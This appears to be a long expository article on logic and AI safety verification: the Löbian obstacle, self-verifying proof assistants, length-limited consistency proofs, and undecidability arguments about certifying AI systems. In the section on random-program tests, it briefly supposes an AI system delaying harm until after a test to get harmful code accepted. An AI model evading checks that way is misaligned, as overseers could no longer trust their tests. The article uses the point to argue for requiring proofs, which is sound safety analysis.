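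Davis and Myreen (2015) obtained an absolute guarantee in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* by working in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light with a stronger logic than Milawa's. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp implement it, then combined this with a proof about the machine code of the program that runs the Lisp. The final theorem is that Milawa, run on that program, never reports a false statement as proved. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust HOL4 instead.

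### Verifying Lean in Lean

Lean, the proof assistant that checked the AI proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the 3-SAT result, has a more expressive logic, and its verification is less complete. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a checker for Lean written in Lean. It rechecked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the standard kernel.

Verifying such a checker involves two separate tasks, showing that the code follows Lean's rules and showing that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Incompleteness rules out only doing the second inside Lean.

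Carneiro has proved that the code's four central functions meet their specifications, assuming some conjectures about Lean's typing rules. The parts of the code that add new definitions and handle inductive types, which Lean uses to define things like the whole numbers, are still unverified. One of the conjectures is that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro published a proof of this in 2019 but later found an error in it. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), a paper on translating Lean's proofs into another system, reported in September that work on a correct proof was continuing.

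Gödel's theorem limited even the verification of the code. For logics of this kind, proving that the checker always stops generally requires axioms about as strong as the logic itself, and Lean cannot prove anything that would imply its own soundness. In this case the claim is also false, because Lean's rules for simplifying expressions loop forever on some contrived inputs.

Carneiro dealt with both problems by giving the checker a limited supply of "fuel". It stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib. The guarantee then covers only what the checker accepts. It doesn't limit how often the checker will run out of fuel on a correct proof.

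Carneiro's 2019 work derived the consistency of Lean's rules from set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes that one cannot reach from smaller ones by taking unions or sets of subsets. The argument does not depend on the faulty proof about types, but it exists only on paper. *Lean4Lean* (2026), the announcement of a talk at the programming-languages conference POPL in January, confirmed that nobody had yet formalised the soundness proof. Carneiro plans to formalise it and state the large-cardinal assumption explicitly.

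### A rule that every generation can keep

Proof assistants rarely have to approve a series of successors. Fallenstein and Kumar studied this problem using the example of an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file.

The problem is manageable if every update must leave the proof checker and the replacement rule unchanged. Someone establishes once that the checker works and that its logic is sound, and each update then needs only a proof that it will behave safely until the next update. The problem is harder if an update may also change the replacement rule, because each version must then rely on proofs about a successor that will itself rely on proofs.

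Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool in HOL4 that proves reflection principles of the form "if HOL proves $A$, then $A$", assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists. The proof of $A$ may not use that assumption. Trusting proofs that assume $n$ inaccessible cardinals requires assuming $n+1$. This resembles the descending ladder of theories, in which each parent must be stronger than its successor.

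Their way round it, which they call model polymorphism, is to turn the position on the ladder into a variable. Let $I(t)$ mean that there are $t$ such cardinals, and let Safe($t,v$) mean that version $v$, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for $t$ updates. The system installs $v$ only if it receives a proof in HOL of

$$\text{for all } t,\quad I(t) \to \text{Safe}(t,v).$$

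From the existence of that proof, the reflection principle gives

$$\text{for all } t,\quad I(t+1) \to \text{Safe}(t,v).$$

The second line has one fewer cardinal than the first. But for the original system to be safe for $t+1$ updates, its replacement needs to be safe for only $t$, which offsets the lost cardinal. Once someone has checked the original system's behaviour before any update, that system satisfies the same condition it imposes on its successors. They can impose the same condition on their own successors, so no generation has to use a weaker rule than the one before it.

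This does not contradict Walsh's theorem that no chain of theories can go on forever with each proving the next one sound. Each version proves only that the next version is safe if there are enough inaccessible cardinals. Someone outside the chain has to supply the assumption that $I(t)$ holds for every $t$. Set theory with a Mahlo cardinal is more than strong enough to provide a setting in which it does. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the logical tools but left building a self-replacing system to future work.

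### Theories that prove their own consistency

Another option is to weaken a theory until Gödel's theorem no longer applies. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001), by the logician Dan Willard, describes consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Each contains an axiom stating that no proof from the theory's axioms, including this one, ends in a contradiction. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent, but Willard showed that a theory can include one and remain consistent if it assumes little enough about how fast numbers grow.

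His best-known examples prove that any two numbers have a sum, but they can't prove that any two numbers have a product. They can still describe multiplication and check particular cases, such as Cole's factorization of $2^{67}-1$, where both factors and their product are given.

Proofs are coded as numbers, and the code of two proofs joined end to end is roughly as large as the product of their codes. A theory that cannot prove that products always exist therefore cannot prove that two proofs can always be joined. The derivability condition D2, which Gödel's and Löb's arguments both use, depends on joining proofs.

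Giving up products is not enough. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that a theory of this general kind cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves even that every number has a successor. So when Willard's theories keep addition, they prove consistency only for a restricted style of proof, semantic tableaux, which has no rule for getting $B$ from $A$ and $A \to B$. Every theorem still has a tableau proof, but that proof can be enormously longer because it cannot build on lemmas.

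Two systems that used such a theory could each prove that the other would never reach a contradiction by tableau proofs. Neither could do much ordinary mathematics, and even elementary reasoning about programs assumes that any two strings of text can be joined. The consistency proof also gives no independent reason to believe that the theory is consistent, since the proof comes almost directly from an axiom. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's argument, which he gave in a stronger theory.

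### Consistency one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he argues that Con($T$) is the wrong way to express consistency. He reads it as an infinite list of claims: proof number 0 does not end in $0=1$, proof number 1 does not end in $0=1$, and so on. Peano arithmetic proves each of these claims.

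That much was already known. Artemov adds a single procedure that takes any number $n$ and constructs a proof in Peano arithmetic of the $n$th claim, and he shows that Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure always succeeds. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, but for any fixed level of complexity, some formula defines truth for sentences up to that level. The procedure finds the most complex formula in the given proof, chooses a definition of truth that covers it, and shows that every line of the proof is true, so the last line is not $0=1$. According to Artemov, this is the kind of consistency proof Hilbert wanted.

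But a much cruder procedure also passes Artemov's test. Given $n$, it checks whether $n$ codes a proof of $0=1$. If not, the procedure writes out the check as a proof of the $n$th claim. If so, $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything, so the procedure extends the contradiction into a proof of the $n$th claim. Any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, even an inconsistent one, proves that this procedure always succeeds, so a theory can pass the test without being consistent. Artemov's own procedure is more informative, but its value lies in the reasoning it uses, not in the fact that it always produces a proof.

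Getting from "for every $n$, $T$ proves that $n$ is not a proof of a contradiction" to "for every $n$, $n$ is not a proof of a contradiction" also requires a reflection principle. The parent in the Löbian obstacle lacks this principle, so Artemov's argument does not help it approve a successor.

### Probability instead of proof

The ways round so far all keep the requirement of proof. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász dropped it in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft from 2013. They wanted a function $P$ that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about $P$ itself, and is almost right about its own values. They proved that such a function exists, obeying the laws of probability and this condition for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

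$$\text{if } a < P(A) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(A) < b\big) = 1.$$

The inequalities have to be strict. Suppose a sentence $G$ is equivalent to "$P(G) < \tfrac12$". If $P(G)$ were below one half, $P$ would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to $G$, which is a contradiction. If $P(G)$ were above one half, $P$ would assign probability 1 to $G$ being false, so $P(G)$ would be 0, which is also a contradiction. So $P(G)$ must be exactly one half. $P$ then assigns probability 1 to $P(G)$ lying in any interval around one half, however narrow, but leaves undecided whether it lies slightly below. That small uncertainty about its own values is enough to avoid the contradiction.

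The draft proves that $P$ exists but gives no way to compute it. No algorithm can compute $P$, even approximately, because $P$ assigns probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and no algorithm can separate those two classes.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable substitute in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences each day as a slow theorem prover supplies new facts. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Many sensible properties follow, because a trader could exploit a persistent flaw in the prices.

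One of these properties is that a logical inductor trusts its own later judgement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this trust with a familiar rule about evidence. A detective's present probability that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should equal the average of the probabilities the detective would hold after seeing each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is. A logical inductor comes to treat its future probabilities in a similar way, although what it learns in the meantime is mathematics. Even if it now assigns a sentence a low probability, the probability it assigns on the condition that it will later be more than 95 percent confident in the sentence is at least 95 percent.

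Self-referential sentences need the same slight blurring as before. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a sentence which says that the algorithm's own probability for it on some later day will be below one half. Given that the later probability is exactly one half, the algorithm assigns the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence is then false. Given only that the later probability is extremely close to one half, the algorithm assigns the sentence a probability of roughly one half. The algorithm therefore trusts its later probabilities except where it can detect that they involve a paradox.

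These guarantees hold only in the limit as the number of days grows, and they put no bound on how wrong the algorithm may be on any particular day. They therefore give no assurance to a parent that has to approve a successor on a given day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It never becomes certain that the theory behind its theorem prover is consistent, because the probability it gives to Con($T$) converges to a value below 1. However, it can act on a high probability, whereas the agent in the Löbian obstacle could act only on a proof.

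The self-trust theorem also concerns the beliefs of a later stage of the same algorithm. It does not cover a successor with a different program or different goals. Demski and colleagues' more recent work on expected-value agents has to account for a successor's goals as well as its beliefs.

### Does the obstacle matter for real agents?

Researchers disagree about whether the Löbian obstacle is a real problem for AI or an artefact of modelling agents as theorem provers. A good reason to think it is an artefact is that a better successor doesn't usually need a new standard of proof. One mathematician or program is better than another mostly because it is better at finding proofs. A successor that finds them a thousand times faster can still submit them to the old checker, so nobody has to establish the soundness of the theory again. The manageable version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating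 system works this way.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle is an elaborate form of the problem of induction, and so is not specific to successors or to Löb's theorem. For example, a chess program that lacks the castling rule can reason flawlessly from the rules it has and still be wrong about the game. The program's logic alone cannot show that its symbols match the board. The essay also questions whether logical inductors are the answer, because an agent that assigns a probability to every formula has to store a vast number of probabilities.

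Most people who take the obstacle seriously study proof because it lets them state exactly what trust requires, not because they expect AI systems to be theorem provers. The agent in the model has perfect information about its environment and unlimited time, yet it still cannot approve an equally powerful agent, so neither faster computers nor better data would remove the difficulty. Humans do trust their own future reasoning, which suggests that some workable rule exists, but nobody has written it down or can say when it fails.

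A commenter on the essay argued that a new interpretation of Löb's theorem does not change the theorem, whereas the proposals in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original paper at least change either the logic or the rule that connects proofs to actions.

The disagreement depends largely on whether successors will be allowed to change the standard by which they accept conclusions. Where a fixed checker decides which conclusions are accepted, as in formal mathematics, the sceptics are right and the obstacle hardly arises. A neural network has no such checker. When its developers retrain it, they may change how it evaluates evidence, so a parent system would have to verify the successor's judgement as well as its conclusions. Löb's theorem does not show that this is impossible, because a neural network has no theory $T$ to which the theorem could apply. But neither a larger axiom nor a fixed checker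 would establish whether the new judgement is good.

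## What happens to the barrier when proofs have a length limit?

No agent can write a proof longer than its memory and lifetime allow. A parent that approves a successor to run a warehouse for a year therefore needs a guarantee only about proofs in the successor's theory $T$ that are short enough for the successor to find within the year. Gödel's second theorem does not rule out such a guarantee, but its proof may be very long.

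Let $\text{Con}_T(n)$ be the sentence "no $T$-proof of a contradiction has $n$ symbols or fewer". If $T$ is consistent, it proves this sentence for each particular $n$, because there are finitely many strings of up to $n$ symbols and a proof in $T$ can go through them one by one. But the number of strings grows exponentially with $n$, and so does the length of this proof. In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether $T$ has much shorter proofs of the same sentences.

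### How short the proofs can be

Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that many familiar theories do have much shorter proofs. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, sets out the known bounds for consistent theories that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise quickly:

- For some $\varepsilon > 0$, every $T$-proof of $\text{Con}_T(n)$ has more than $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols. Friedman had already found a bound of this form.
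- If $T$ has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of its objects, it has a proof of $\text{Con}_T(n)$ whose length is at most polynomial in $n$. The same is true of Peano arithmetic and standard set theory, which have infinitely many axioms.
- In 1987 Pudlák narrowed the gap for proof systems with an extra rule, which lets a proof name an object after showing that one exists. The shortest proof then has at least $cn/(\log n)^2$ symbols for some constant $c>0$ and all large $n$. For theories of the finitely axiomatised kind, it has at most $Cn$ symbols for some constant $C$.

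The lower bound comes from a length-limited version of Gödel's argument. For each $n$, let $\delta(n)$ be the sentence "this sentence has no $T$-proof of $n$ symbols or fewer". If $\delta(n)$ had such a proof, $T$ could verify that proof and so refute $\delta(n)$. The proof and the refutation together would give a contradiction in $T$ whose length is at most polynomial in $n$. Since $T$ is consistent, $\delta(n)$ is true and all its proofs are longer than $n$ symbols.

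Formalizing this reasoning in $T$ gives a very short proof that $\text{Con}_T(m)$ implies $\delta(n)$. A short proof of $\text{Con}_T(m)$ would therefore yield a proof of $\delta(n)$ with fewer than $n$ symbols, which is impossible. So any proof of $\text{Con}_T(m)$ in $T$ needs almost $n$ symbols, which is at least some fixed root of $m$.

The upper bound uses partial definitions of truth, as Artemov's procedure does, but covers all proofs of up to $n$ symbols at once. Limiting the length of the proofs also limits the complexity of their formulas, so a single truth definition of polynomial size is enough. $T$ proves that every line of these proofs is true, one length at a time from 0 up to $n$.

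If $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, roughly the length of a 500-page book, even an alphabet of two symbols gives about $2 \times 10^{301{,}030}$ strings of up to $n$ symbols, so no computer could write out the exhaustive proof. With base-2 logarithms, the 1987 formulas put the shortest proof between about $2{,}500c$ and $1{,}000{,}000C$ symbols. If $C$ were 1,000, which is only an assumption, the proof would take up at most about a gigabyte, and a laptop could check it. In *Goedel's Second*, Friedman describes the actual numbers for systems close to mathematical practice as rather unclear.

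Adding Con($T$) as an axiom makes the proof far shorter, because $\text{Con}_T(1{,}000{,}000)$ then follows by substituting one number, with 20 binary digits, into a general statement. The length of such proofs grows only like $\log n$. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, points out that Gödel's second theorem therefore follows from the lower bound on proofs in $T$. If $T$ proved Con($T$), it would have proofs of $\text{Con}_T(n)$ of length about $\log n$, which is below that bound for large $n$.

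### When the other theory is stronger

The polynomial upper bound applies when the verifier and the prover use the same theory. Suppose the verifier uses Peano arithmetic and the prover uses ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can still prove each sentence $\text{Con}_{\text{ZFC}}(n)$ by exhaustive search. But it cannot use the shorter method, because it cannot show that the axioms of ZFC are true.

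Pudlák conjectured that there is often no good substitute for the shorter method in cases like this. In the weaker form of the conjecture, for every theory $S$ there is some consistent theory $T$ for which no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest $S$-proofs of $\text{Con}_T(n)$. In the stronger form, this holds whenever $T$ proves Con($S$), as ZFC does for Peano arithmetic.

$S$ can have short proofs of $T$'s length-limited consistency even when $T$ has an axiom that $S$ cannot prove. Pavel Hrubeš constructed a true but unprovable sentence that yields such a $T$ when added to $S$. Freund and Pakhomov gave a less artificial example in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA), but it has polynomial-length proofs that PA with slow consistency added reaches no contradiction within $n$ symbols.

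The weaker form of the conjecture has an equivalent in propositional logic, which deals with formulas built from true-or-false variables. A tautology is a formula that is true for every setting of its variables, such as "$p$ or not $p$". A propositional proof system is any method of certifying all tautologies, and only tautologies, with certificates that a computer can check quickly. A system is length-optimal if no other system has certificates that are more than polynomially shorter. In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved that the weaker conjecture is true exactly when no length-optimal system exists.

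One can encode a string of up to $n$ symbols with true-or-false variables and write "this string is not a $T$-proof of a contradiction" as a polynomial-size formula, which is a tautology exactly when $\text{Con}_T(n)$ is true. In the other direction, every sound theory gives a proof system in which a certificate for a formula is a proof in the theory that the formula is a tautology. Stronger theories seem to give shorter certificates for some tautologies, and the conjecture amounts to saying that no single theory achieves all of these reductions in length.

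"This formula is a tautology" is a coNP claim, like "no 300 users of this network are all friends with one another", because one setting of the variables that makes the formula false refutes it. If NP equalled coNP, some proof system would have polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. That system would be length-optimal, so Pudlák's conjecture would be false. A proof of the conjecture would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP and P differs from NP. Nobody knows whether the converse holds.

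The AI results of late 2026 have not proved Pudlák's conjecture. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) and *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) treated it as open in April and June. The AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not decide it, since an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time. A proof of the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, which Aaronson still described as unproved on 24 November, after the AI proofs of its algebraic analogue.

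Somebody could refute the conjecture by finding a length-optimal proof system, without settling P versus NP. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them about optimal proof systems, NP versus coNP or length-limited consistency.

### From the existence of a proof to the time it takes to find

A short proof may exist and still be hard to find. Gödel raised this problem in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann on 20 March 1956 (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He considered a machine that decides whether a given formula has a proof of length $n$. A machine can do this by trying every string of that length. Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with $n$, in the worst case, for the best possible machine.

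If the number of steps grew only like $n$ or $n^2$, Gödel wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. One could choose a very large $n$, and if the machine found no proof of that length, there would be little point in thinking further about the problem. Turing had shown twenty years earlier that no machine can decide whether a formula has a proof of any length at all. Gödel's length limit makes the question decidable, so the remaining question is how much computation this takes. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, says it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

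Pudlák's conjecture also has a version about finding proofs, which states that for every $S$ there is a $T$ for which no algorithm can construct $S$-proofs of $\text{Con}_T(n)$ in polynomial time. This version also implies P ≠ NP. The difficulty doesn't arise between two systems with the same familiar theory, because Pudlák's upper bound comes with a procedure that a program can follow to write out the proof.

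If P = NP, the length-limited barrier would largely disappear. Pudlák shows that some theory $S$ would then have polynomial-length proofs of $\text{Con}_T(n)$ for every consistent theory $T$ of the kind he considers. Gödel's second theorem would still apply, so $S$ could not prove the unlimited sentence $\text{Con}(S)$.

### One proof for every length

Löb's theorem also has a length-limited version, which at first sight seems to contradict Pudlák's upper bound. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, writes $\Box_k A$ for "some proof of at most $k$ characters proves $A$". Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a computable limit on proof length. If $f$ grows fast enough, then for some threshold $\hat{k}$:

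$$\text{if } T \vdash \text{for all } k,\ \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k), \quad \text{then } T \vdash \text{for all } k > \hat{k},\ p(k).$$

The condition on $f$ depends on $\mathcal{E}(k)$, a bound on the length of the verification in $T$ that a given $k$-character proof exists. For every constant $a$, $f(k)$ must eventually exceed every constant multiple of $\mathcal{E}(a\log k)$. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}$ to be roughly linear in well-designed theorem provers, in which case $f$ only has to outgrow every multiple of $\log k$. For example, a limit of $\sqrt{k}$ characters grows fast enough, but a limit of $10\log k$ does not.

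The logarithm appears because writing down $k$ takes on the order of $\log k$ symbols. Critch's proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof length. It uses a limit $g(k)$ that grows faster than $\log k$ but stays far enough below $f(k)$, and a formula $\psi(k)$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box_{g(k)}\psi(k) \to p(k)$.

1. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters. $T$ can verify that this proof exists and combine the two facts into a proof of $p(k)$. For large $k$ the result fits within $f(k)$ characters, so $p(k)$ follows by the assumption of the theorem.
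2. Step 1 shows that $\Box_{g(k)}\psi(k)$ implies $p(k)$, which is what $\psi(k)$ says. So $T$ has a single proof, of some fixed length, that $\psi(k)$ holds for all large $k$.
3. Substituting a particular $k$ into that proof adds only about $\log k$ characters. Each $\psi(k)$ therefore has a proof within the limit $g(k)$ once $k$ is large enough, and by step 1, $p(k)$ holds.

Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one.

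FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself once their length limit $k$ is large enough. Let $p(k)$ be "FairBot with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy". FairBot's program guarantees that $\Box_k\,p(k) \to p(k)$ for every $k$, so the result follows from the theorem. It may seem instead that each copy will wait for the other until the search runs out, and Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first. Critch extends the result to programs with different code that follow a similar rule. So two equally powerful systems with limited resources can prove something useful about each other's behaviour, although neither proves that the other's theory is sound.

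Critch's theorem does not contradict Pudlák's upper bound, though the two appear to conflict when $p(k)$ is $0=1$. In that case, $\Box_n\,p(n) \to p(n)$ is just $\text{Con}_T(n)$, which $T$ proves for every $n$. Critch's theorem would let $T$ prove $0=1$ only if one proof covered every $k$. Pudlák's method instead gives a separate proof for each $n$, and these proofs get longer as $n$ grows. No single proof could replace them, because substituting $n$ into it would give a proof of $\text{Con}_T(n)$ with only about $\log n$ symbols, which is below Pudlák's lower bound.

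### What an agent with a finite life can certify

Pudlák's method proves that every line of a short proof is true, which is stronger than consistency. This gives the parent the step it lacked in the Löbian obstacle. For a fixed $n$, the parent can prove that if the successor has a $T$-proof of at most $n$ symbols that an action is safe, then the action is safe. The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory, provided the successor ignores longer proofs.

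The limit restricts the length of the successor's proofs, not the range of cases they cover. A proof of a million symbols can show that a control program never exceeds a speed limit, whatever its input and however long it runs.

The two systems can also prove each other consistent up to a length limit, even if their axioms differ slightly. ZFC and ZFC with the continuum hypothesis cannot prove each other consistent without such a limit. But a program can turn any contradiction in the larger theory into one in ZFC that is at most polynomially longer, and ZFC can prove that this conversion always works. Each theory therefore has polynomial-length proofs that the other reaches no contradiction within $n$ symbols.

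These approvals become harder to pass on through a line of successors, because the parent's proof may have to be longer than any proof it approves. If $C$ were 1,000, a parent with room for a trillion symbols could approve a successor limited to a billion, which could approve one limited to a million. The known bounds leave open whether the limit must shrink with each successor. They do show that a parent cannot use a short proof to approve an equal that will write vastly longer ones. Raising the successor's limit from a million symbols to a billion raises the 1987 lower bound on the length of the parent's proof about 440-fold.

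Like an unlimited self-proof, the approval gives an outsider no independent evidence that $T$ is consistent, since an inconsistent $T$ would prove $\text{Con}_T(n)$ too.

If the successor's theory is stronger, Pudlák's conjecture suggests that the parent's proofs may become impractically long as the limit grows. Any particular limit can still be easy for some verifier. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) points out that one can add a sentence such as $\text{Con}_T(1{,}000)$ to the verifier's axioms. A designer could do the same with a limit of a billion symbols, enough for the successor's lifetime. The new axiom would concern only finitely many strings, but too many to check, so the designer would need some other reason to believe it.

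## Does undecidability show that no AI system can be verified?

Undecidability does not show that advanced AI cannot be verified, although several recent papers conclude that it does. A theorem that Turing proved in 1936 implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever do something harmful. But a particular AI system may still have a proof of safety, and a builder can choose to run only programs that come with one.

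### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing asked whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If a program $D$ always answered this correctly, someone could write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program $p$ and uses $D$ to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own code. $G$ then loops forever if $D$ answers yes and stops if $D$ answers no. When $G$ is run on its own code, it therefore loops if $D$ answers that it stops, and stops if $D$ answers that it loops. $D$ is wrong either way, so $D$ cannot exist.

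Half of the halting problem is still solvable, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. No procedure can eventually confirm every program that never stops without also wrongly confirming some that do stop. If one could, running it alongside the program would always settle whether the program stops, and the halting problem would be decidable.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. To see why, suppose that a program which runs forever without output lacks the property (if it has it, the same argument works for the opposite property), and let $q$ be a program that has the property. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we can write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ without output and then behaves like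 $q$. The new program has the property exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given program has the property would solve the halting problem.

The same method works for safety. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs and must block any that would open a safe. A program that runs $M$ on $w$ and then opens the safe is harmless exactly when $M$ never stops. The gatekeeper can catch every harmful program by running it until the safe opens, but no procedure eventually clears every harmless one. For the rule "every customer eventually gets an answer", Pérez-Acle shows that no procedure can confirm every program that complies, and none can confirm every program that doesn't. Answering one customer doesn't show that the program will answer the next, and a customer who is still waiting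 may yet get an answer.

### One program or every program

Undecidability theorems show that for every verifier, there is a program it fails to judge correctly. That program may differ from one verifier to another, so the theorems do not imply that all verifiers fail on the same program. For any single program, one of the two possible answers is right, and a proof about that program can show which.

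The distinction was at issue in a dispute over *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued from the halting problem that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

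Some individual programs are hard to verify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, and no counterexample exists below $4 \times 10^{18}$. Nobody can certify this program today, but a proof of the conjecture would certify it. A program that opens the safe if it finds a contradiction in ZFC is harmless if ZFC is consistent. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger theory can.

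Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run any program as a subroutine. Undecidability then applies to a single machine, because no algorithm can predict what it will do on every input. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines.

Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable limits. A web browser runs whatever scripts a page supplies, so if it had unlimited memory, no algorithm could predict which pages would make it hang. But if the browser gives scripts no instruction for reading the user's files, a proof about the browser can show that no script will read them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, but such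 a system can still be provably restricted in some respects. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws the more modest conclusion that computational limits count against a general procedure for certifying alignment, but don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

### Accepting only programs with certificates

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs it must admit from the larger set of safe programs it may admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if it admits every program in the first set and no unsafe ones. For instance, the eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run in the core of the Linux operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier must attach a proof of safety to the program, and the verifier only checks that proof.

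A verifier that never certifies an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. For any such verifier, one can write a program $q$ that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, $q$ would open the safe, and the verifier would have certified an unsafe program. So no such certificate exists, and $q$ searches forever without opening the safe. Pérez-Acle built this program for four simple verifiers, and each time it was fewer than a thousand characters longer than the verifier.

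$q$ has no practical use, so how often ordinary programs cause trouble matters more. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but running them for 128 steps missed none. These programs were short, and nobody had designed them to deceive. An AI system trying to get harmful code accepted could easily delay the harm until after the test, which is a good reason to demand a proof.

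### A question that a system cannot answer about itself

Anyone who knows that the verifier makes no mistakes can see that $q$ is safe, although the verifier can never certify it. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use this difference to prove that an accurate and trusted AI system cannot reason at human level. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human can prove a solution.

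In the simplest version, the system $A$ always stops, and its task is to determine whether programs stop. The problem program runs $A$ on the program's own code. If $A$ answers that the program stops, the program loops forever, and otherwise the program stops at once. An accurate $A$ cannot answer that the program stops, because the program would then loop forever. A user who assumes that $A$ is accurate can therefore prove that the program stops.

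Trust is hardly necessary here, since the user could run the program and watch it stop. Trust matters in the general version, where the program receives another program $P$ and a record of $A$'s work on $P$. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that $P$ always stops, the program runs $P$ on the same two inputs. Otherwise it stops at once. To know that the program stops on every input, the user must know that $A$ will never wrongly approve any $P$, and no number of test runs could establish that. $A$ cannot correctly approve the program itself, because if the program were given its own code and the record of that approval, it would start running itself on the same input over and over.

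The user has an advantage over $A$ because the user can add the premise that $A$ is accurate. This premise is a reflection principle, like the one a parent needs before it can rely on its successor's proofs. If developers changed $A$ to use the premise to approve the program, they would have a new system $A'$, and Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the same construction then produces a problem program for $A'$. The user's proof also depends on the premise, so if $A$ is inaccurate, the user may reach a false conclusion.

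The proof does not require the user to be human. A second AI system $B$ that assumes $A$ is accurate can solve $A$'s problem program, and $A$ can do the same for $B$. If a person's reasoning could be written as a program, that person would have a problem program too. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior. Their theorem is best read as a result about any reasoner's verdicts on programs built from its own code. Two systems can handle only some of each other's problem cases, because one can also write a program that runs both and loops if either approves it.

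The difficulty remains even if the system is allowed some error. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always finishes but may abstain. When it does answer, its probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. They construct a randomised program that repeatedly runs the system on the program's own code to estimate how often it answers "halts". If that is more than half the time, the program loops forever, and if less, it stops. A system that meets the accuracy requirement must always abstain on this program, which halts with probability at least 0.99.

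### Complexity and compliance

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that a fixed verifier cannot certify every case in which an AI system complies with a policy, because some cases contain too much information. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million zeros.

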